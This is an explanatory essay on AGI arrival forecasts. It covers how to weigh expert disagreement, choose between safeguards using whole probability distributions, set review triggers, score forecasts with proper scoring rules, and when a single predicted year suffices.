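Ord argues that when experts continue to disagree, forecasters should spread their probability over a wide range of years. In early 2025, for example, Amodei expected systems equivalent to a country of geniuses "almost certainly no later than 2030", while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who is nearly certain of one view must think the other side is very unlikely to see things more clearly. Yet Ord says that among equally well-informed people, the other side sees more clearly half the time.

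A small calculation shows how much confidence a narrow forecast requires. Suppose a forecaster's own analysis gives a 90% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2031, while equally informed colleagues together give those years 20%. If she puts a weight of w on her own analysis, her combined chance is

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)

With equal weights, this is 55%. To keep it at 80%, she must give her own analysis at least 86% of the weight, about six times as much as everyone else's combined.

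Agreeing on a definition of AGI would remove only part of the disagreement over dates. Amodei and Erdil were predicting different things, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

A forecaster may also have evidence that others lack. An engineer who has used an unreleased model has less reason to defer to people who haven't. METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic gave its readers a similar reason to move away from older forecasts. But thezvi, Lifland and Lifland's colleagues had all seen the report and still disagreed about 2027.

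If forecasters defer to one another, their published dates also become less informative, because nobody can tell how many separate judgements the dates are based on. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing both their own view and the one they reach after deferring.

Another of Ord's arguments, which doesn't require anyone to defer, is that individual experts already hold wide distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. In an Epoch AI summary of leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

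The argument from disagreement is therefore strong for ministers, investors and others who cannot judge the technical evidence, and weaker for people with evidence their peers have not seen. It doesn't determine how wide anyone's distribution of arrival dates should be.

A wide distribution also doesn't allow people to choose whichever date suits them. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until AGI is almost here. The AI Futures Project expects another year of evidence to narrow its uncertainty on average, but says it could grow if AGI starts to look further away.

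### Choosing between two safeguards

Suppose that in January 2027 a government is considering two safeguards against the dangers of AGI. The small one takes a year to build, costs 3 units and is worth 40. The large one takes four years, costs 20 and is worth 100. A safeguard is worth nothing if AGI arrives before it is finished, and the small one adds nothing once the large one is finished.

Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay gives roughly a 15% chance of arrival before 2028, 40% in 2028–2030 and 45% later. Ord's gives roughly 5%, 15% and 80%. (These are approximate readings, and the chances before 2028 are partly guesses.) The expected value of building both safeguards is

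40 × chance of 2028–2030 + 100 × chance of later arrival − 23

The table compares this with building only one:

| Basis for the decision | Small only | Large only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median, 2030 | **37** | −20 | 17 |
| Kokotajlo's whole distribution | 31 | 25 | **38** |
| Ord's median, 2038 | 37 | **80** | 77 |
| Ord's whole distribution | 35 | 60 | **63** |

Someone who planned around Kokotajlo's median alone would build only the small safeguard, and someone who planned around Ord's would build only the large one. If they used the whole distributions, each would build both safeguards. The eight years between the medians would no longer affect the choice, because each man gives a substantial chance to dates that the other considers more likely.

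Planning around a median can also let a small revision change a policy. If Kokotajlo's median moved from 2030 to 2031, a government that used only the median would switch from the small safeguard to the large one, even though the probabilities might have changed by only a few percentage points.

The government can make this choice without a precise distribution. The large safeguard is worth adding to the small one if the chance of arrival after 2030 is above 20/60, or 33%. The small one is worth adding to the large one if the chance of arrival in 2028–2030 is above 3/40, or 7.5%. Experts who disagree about the exact date may still agree that both conditions hold.

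If the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the November range, the large safeguard is worth adding only if at least two-thirds of the remaining probability lies after 2030. A government that accepted this forecast might reasonably build only the small safeguard. But the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and allowing for one would make the large safeguard more attractive.

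The example also assumes that early and late AGI are equally dangerous. If an early arrival would be worse because people are less prepared, the quick safeguard deserves extra weight. Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI's dangers may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on early arrival.

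His own example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He used to think he had no time to write another, but on his own distribution, the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI. But quick projects have a further advantage, because fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later.

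### Planning with scenarios and triggers

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and its consequences would be severe. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to plan for early AGI in the same way. They consider predictions of specific years a weak signal and trends in compute and investment a much more robust one.

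A scenario needs a rough date because the world will change before AGI arrives. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the United States to have the same president as now, and the leading AI companies and technology to be much the same. By 2035 other companies may lead, China will have had 13 years to respond to export controls, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed public opinion. He therefore advises people who plan for late arrival to rely less on today's leaders and to be more open to policies that would be impossible now.

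Sarma and colleagues also recommend forecasts that are conditional on what governments do. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any available action would change that chance. Lifland's estimates of how long a mandatory wait would delay automated AI research are more useful to a legislator, because they show how a decision could change the date.

#### Signs that should prompt a review

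Planners can decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. The two thresholds at the top of this table come from Sarma and colleagues, and the other rows are adapted from their lists of indicators:

| Observable development | What it would suggest | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own | AGI may arrive early | Plans that assume decades of warning |
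| AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Progress may soon accelerate | Plans that assume today's pace |
| More expensive training runs stop producing more capable models | Current methods may be near their limits | Plans that assume AGI within a few years |
| AI carries out complex cyberattacks on its own in tests | It may be dangerous before its release | Security rules and access |
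| Wages, employment or productivity shift | AI is spreading through the economy | Support for workers |

These triggers work only if somebody can observe them. METR's current tasks are too short to measure performance on projects that last several weeks. Only AI companies can see how much of their research is done by AI, and Sarma and colleagues expect each company to hesitate to be the only one publishing such figures, for fear of competitors and regulators. Anthropic has published one figure, 26% in August, but it may not measure quite the same thing as the 50% threshold.

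Sarma and colleagues do not want the triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People struggle to choose the right threshold in advance and argue about its importance once AI reaches it. But without a commitment, a government could ignore a trigger as easily as it ignored those earlier achievements. One compromise is to promise a review within a fixed time but leave its outcome open.

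A trigger also needs to leave enough time to act. Governments can adjust support for workers as jobs disappear, but expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration, so Sarma and colleagues want that groundwork done beforehand. They would base security measures on what an AI system can do in tests, without waiting for a company to sell the system. They would also fund research steadily whatever the forecast.

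Preparing early also has drawbacks. It uses money that could have gone to present problems, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups or discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Sarma and colleagues point out that fear of a catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of precaution. They prefer measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as expertise within government and independent testing of AI systems.

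This advice is sensible for slow institutions, but it may not help much if AGI comes soon. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready if AGI arrives before 2030. They also say the difference between 2027 and 2030 is of "limited operational consequence". That is true of the large safeguard in the example above, which would be too late for either date, but not of the small one, which would be too late for 2027 and ready well before 2030.

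### The case for naming a year

A named year is easy to check. If someone predicts AGI by the end of 2027, people who agree on a definition can see on 1 January 2028 whether it exists. Ord's 80% interval, by contrast, covers almost every year from 2029 to 2126. With an interval that wide, a forecaster will rarely have to admit a mistake, and an official can always find a reason to wait.

Past predictions of AI were often hard to learn from because most were informal, with unclear targets, and nobody tracked them systematically. In an analysis of 95 of them, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' predictions could not be distinguished from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

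Precise dates also expose the assumptions behind a forecast. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland says vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a scenario in detail is valuable even if that scenario is unlikely. *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers, so its forecasters could later grade it, and they had published the model, so titotal could find a bug in it. Neither would have been possible with a statement that powerful AI might arrive in the next few decades.

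Single years are also easy to compare. The AI Futures Project reported in one sentence how far Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved in early 2026. Describing the change in his whole distribution would have taken a chart.

A shared date can help people coordinate. Moore's law began as an observation about growth in the number of components on a chip and became a timetable for the industry. Companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Safety researchers and regulators could likewise plan their work around a shared AGI date. But an early date can attract money and staff to the companies building AGI, which might make AGI arrive sooner.

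The main risk of naming a year is that people hold the forecaster to it too strictly. *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate how events might unfold, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss everyone associated with it if 2027 passes uneventfully. That alone would not justify dismissing them, since Kokotajlo's distribution in the essay gave only about a 15% chance that AI better than top experts would arrive by the end of 2027.

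Forecasters can keep most of these advantages by giving three dates. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts when AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It also gives reasons for each part of the range. The date could come earlier if AI speeds up its own development, or later if compute is scarce or AI can't keep learning. The chance of a date after 2045 reflects a remaining worry about being "fundamentally wrong about everything". Critics can dispute each reason separately, and readers can soon check the 25% forecast for 2027.

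### How to score a distribution

Weather forecasters have long used methods that reward a probability distribution for being both narrow and right. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) states the principle as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Forecasts are sharp if they concentrate probability on a few outcomes, and calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

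A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In the versions used here, lower is better. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, so they gain nothing by pretending to be more or less certain than they are.

One widely used rule is the continuous ranked probability score. For a forecast of AGI by year, it is

score = sum over all years of (F − A)²

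F is the forecast chance that AGI exists by the end of a given year, and A is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The rule therefore adds up the squared errors on one yes-or-no question per year. If someone names a single year with complete certainty, their score is the number of years they miss by.

Take three invented forecasters. One names 2031. Another gives 50% to 2031 and 25% to each of the years beside it. The third gives every year from 2027 to 2035 an equal chance of one in nine. Their scores are:

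| | AGI in 2031 | AGI in 2030 or 2032 | AGI in 2035 | Average if the narrow forecast has the true chances | Average if the wide forecast has the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | **0** | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.22 |
| Narrow | 0.13 | **0.63** | 3.63 | **0.38** | 1.90 |
| Wide | 0.74 | 0.85 | **2.52** | 0.80 | **1.48** |

The single year scores best only if it is exactly right. The narrow forecast does better if that year is off by one, and the wide forecast does best if AGI arrives in 2035. On average, the forecast that matches the true chances scores best, so people should expect a worse score if they widen a forecast just to avoid embarrassment or narrow it just to sound confident.

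*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that different proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If AGI arrives in 2035, the wide forecaster scores 2.2, while the other two get an infinite penalty because they gave that year no chance. Forecasters who want a fair comparison should agree on the rule before they know the result.

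#### Scoring before AGI arrives

AGI will first arrive only once, so each method's prediction of the year can be scored only once, and a single score depends heavily on luck. The usual remedy, described in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), is to average each method's scores over many cases. For AGI, those cases have to be smaller milestones, and Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months.

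From 2021 to 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark results with what happened. Forecasters had given some of the high results very little probability, so those forecasts were too narrow as well as too low. Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

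A wide distribution over AGI dates can also be scored year by year. Kokotajlo's distribution in the essay gave about a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and Ord's about 20%. If it hasn't happened by then, Kokotajlo's squared error on that question will be 0.30 and Ord's 0.04. If it has, Kokotajlo's will be 0.20 and Ord's 0.64. (They use slightly different definitions, so the comparison is only approximate.)

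Forecasts of progress before AGI can turn out wrong sooner than forecasts of AGI itself. A distribution that spans decades can still be far too narrow about the next three months. Even the most aggressive model that Lifland and colleagues used in August gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They later inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report. If that estimate is right, the model's squared error on this question is at least 0.92.

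### When one year is enough

If someone insists on a single year, the best choice depends on the consequences of being wrong. *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013) uses the median, which minimises the average size of the error. The median is reasonable if predicting a year too early is as bad as predicting a year too late.

For most preparations it doesn't. If a safeguard is finished too early, its builders have spent money sooner than necessary, but if it is finished too late, people face AGI without it. Suppose each year of lateness costs a and each year of earliness costs b. The best target is the date by which the chance of AGI reaches

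b / (a + b)

If being ready late is nine times as bad as being ready early, the target is the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. That date is 2027 in Kokotajlo's distribution in the essay and 2029 in Ord's, so their deadlines are two years apart, although their medians are eight years apart.

A single year can serve as a deadline for a team with one project, for whom planning around a whole probability distribution may not be worth the effort. It is also enough to track how a forecaster's views change, to compare people who use the same definition, and to write a scenario that readers can criticise in detail.

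A single predicted year is not enough for a government or foundation that can fund many projects at once, because it needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before each project is finished. It is also not enough for judging a forecaster when the year passes, or for deciding how much to spend on protection against an early arrival. thezvi applies this to 2027, calling a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback.
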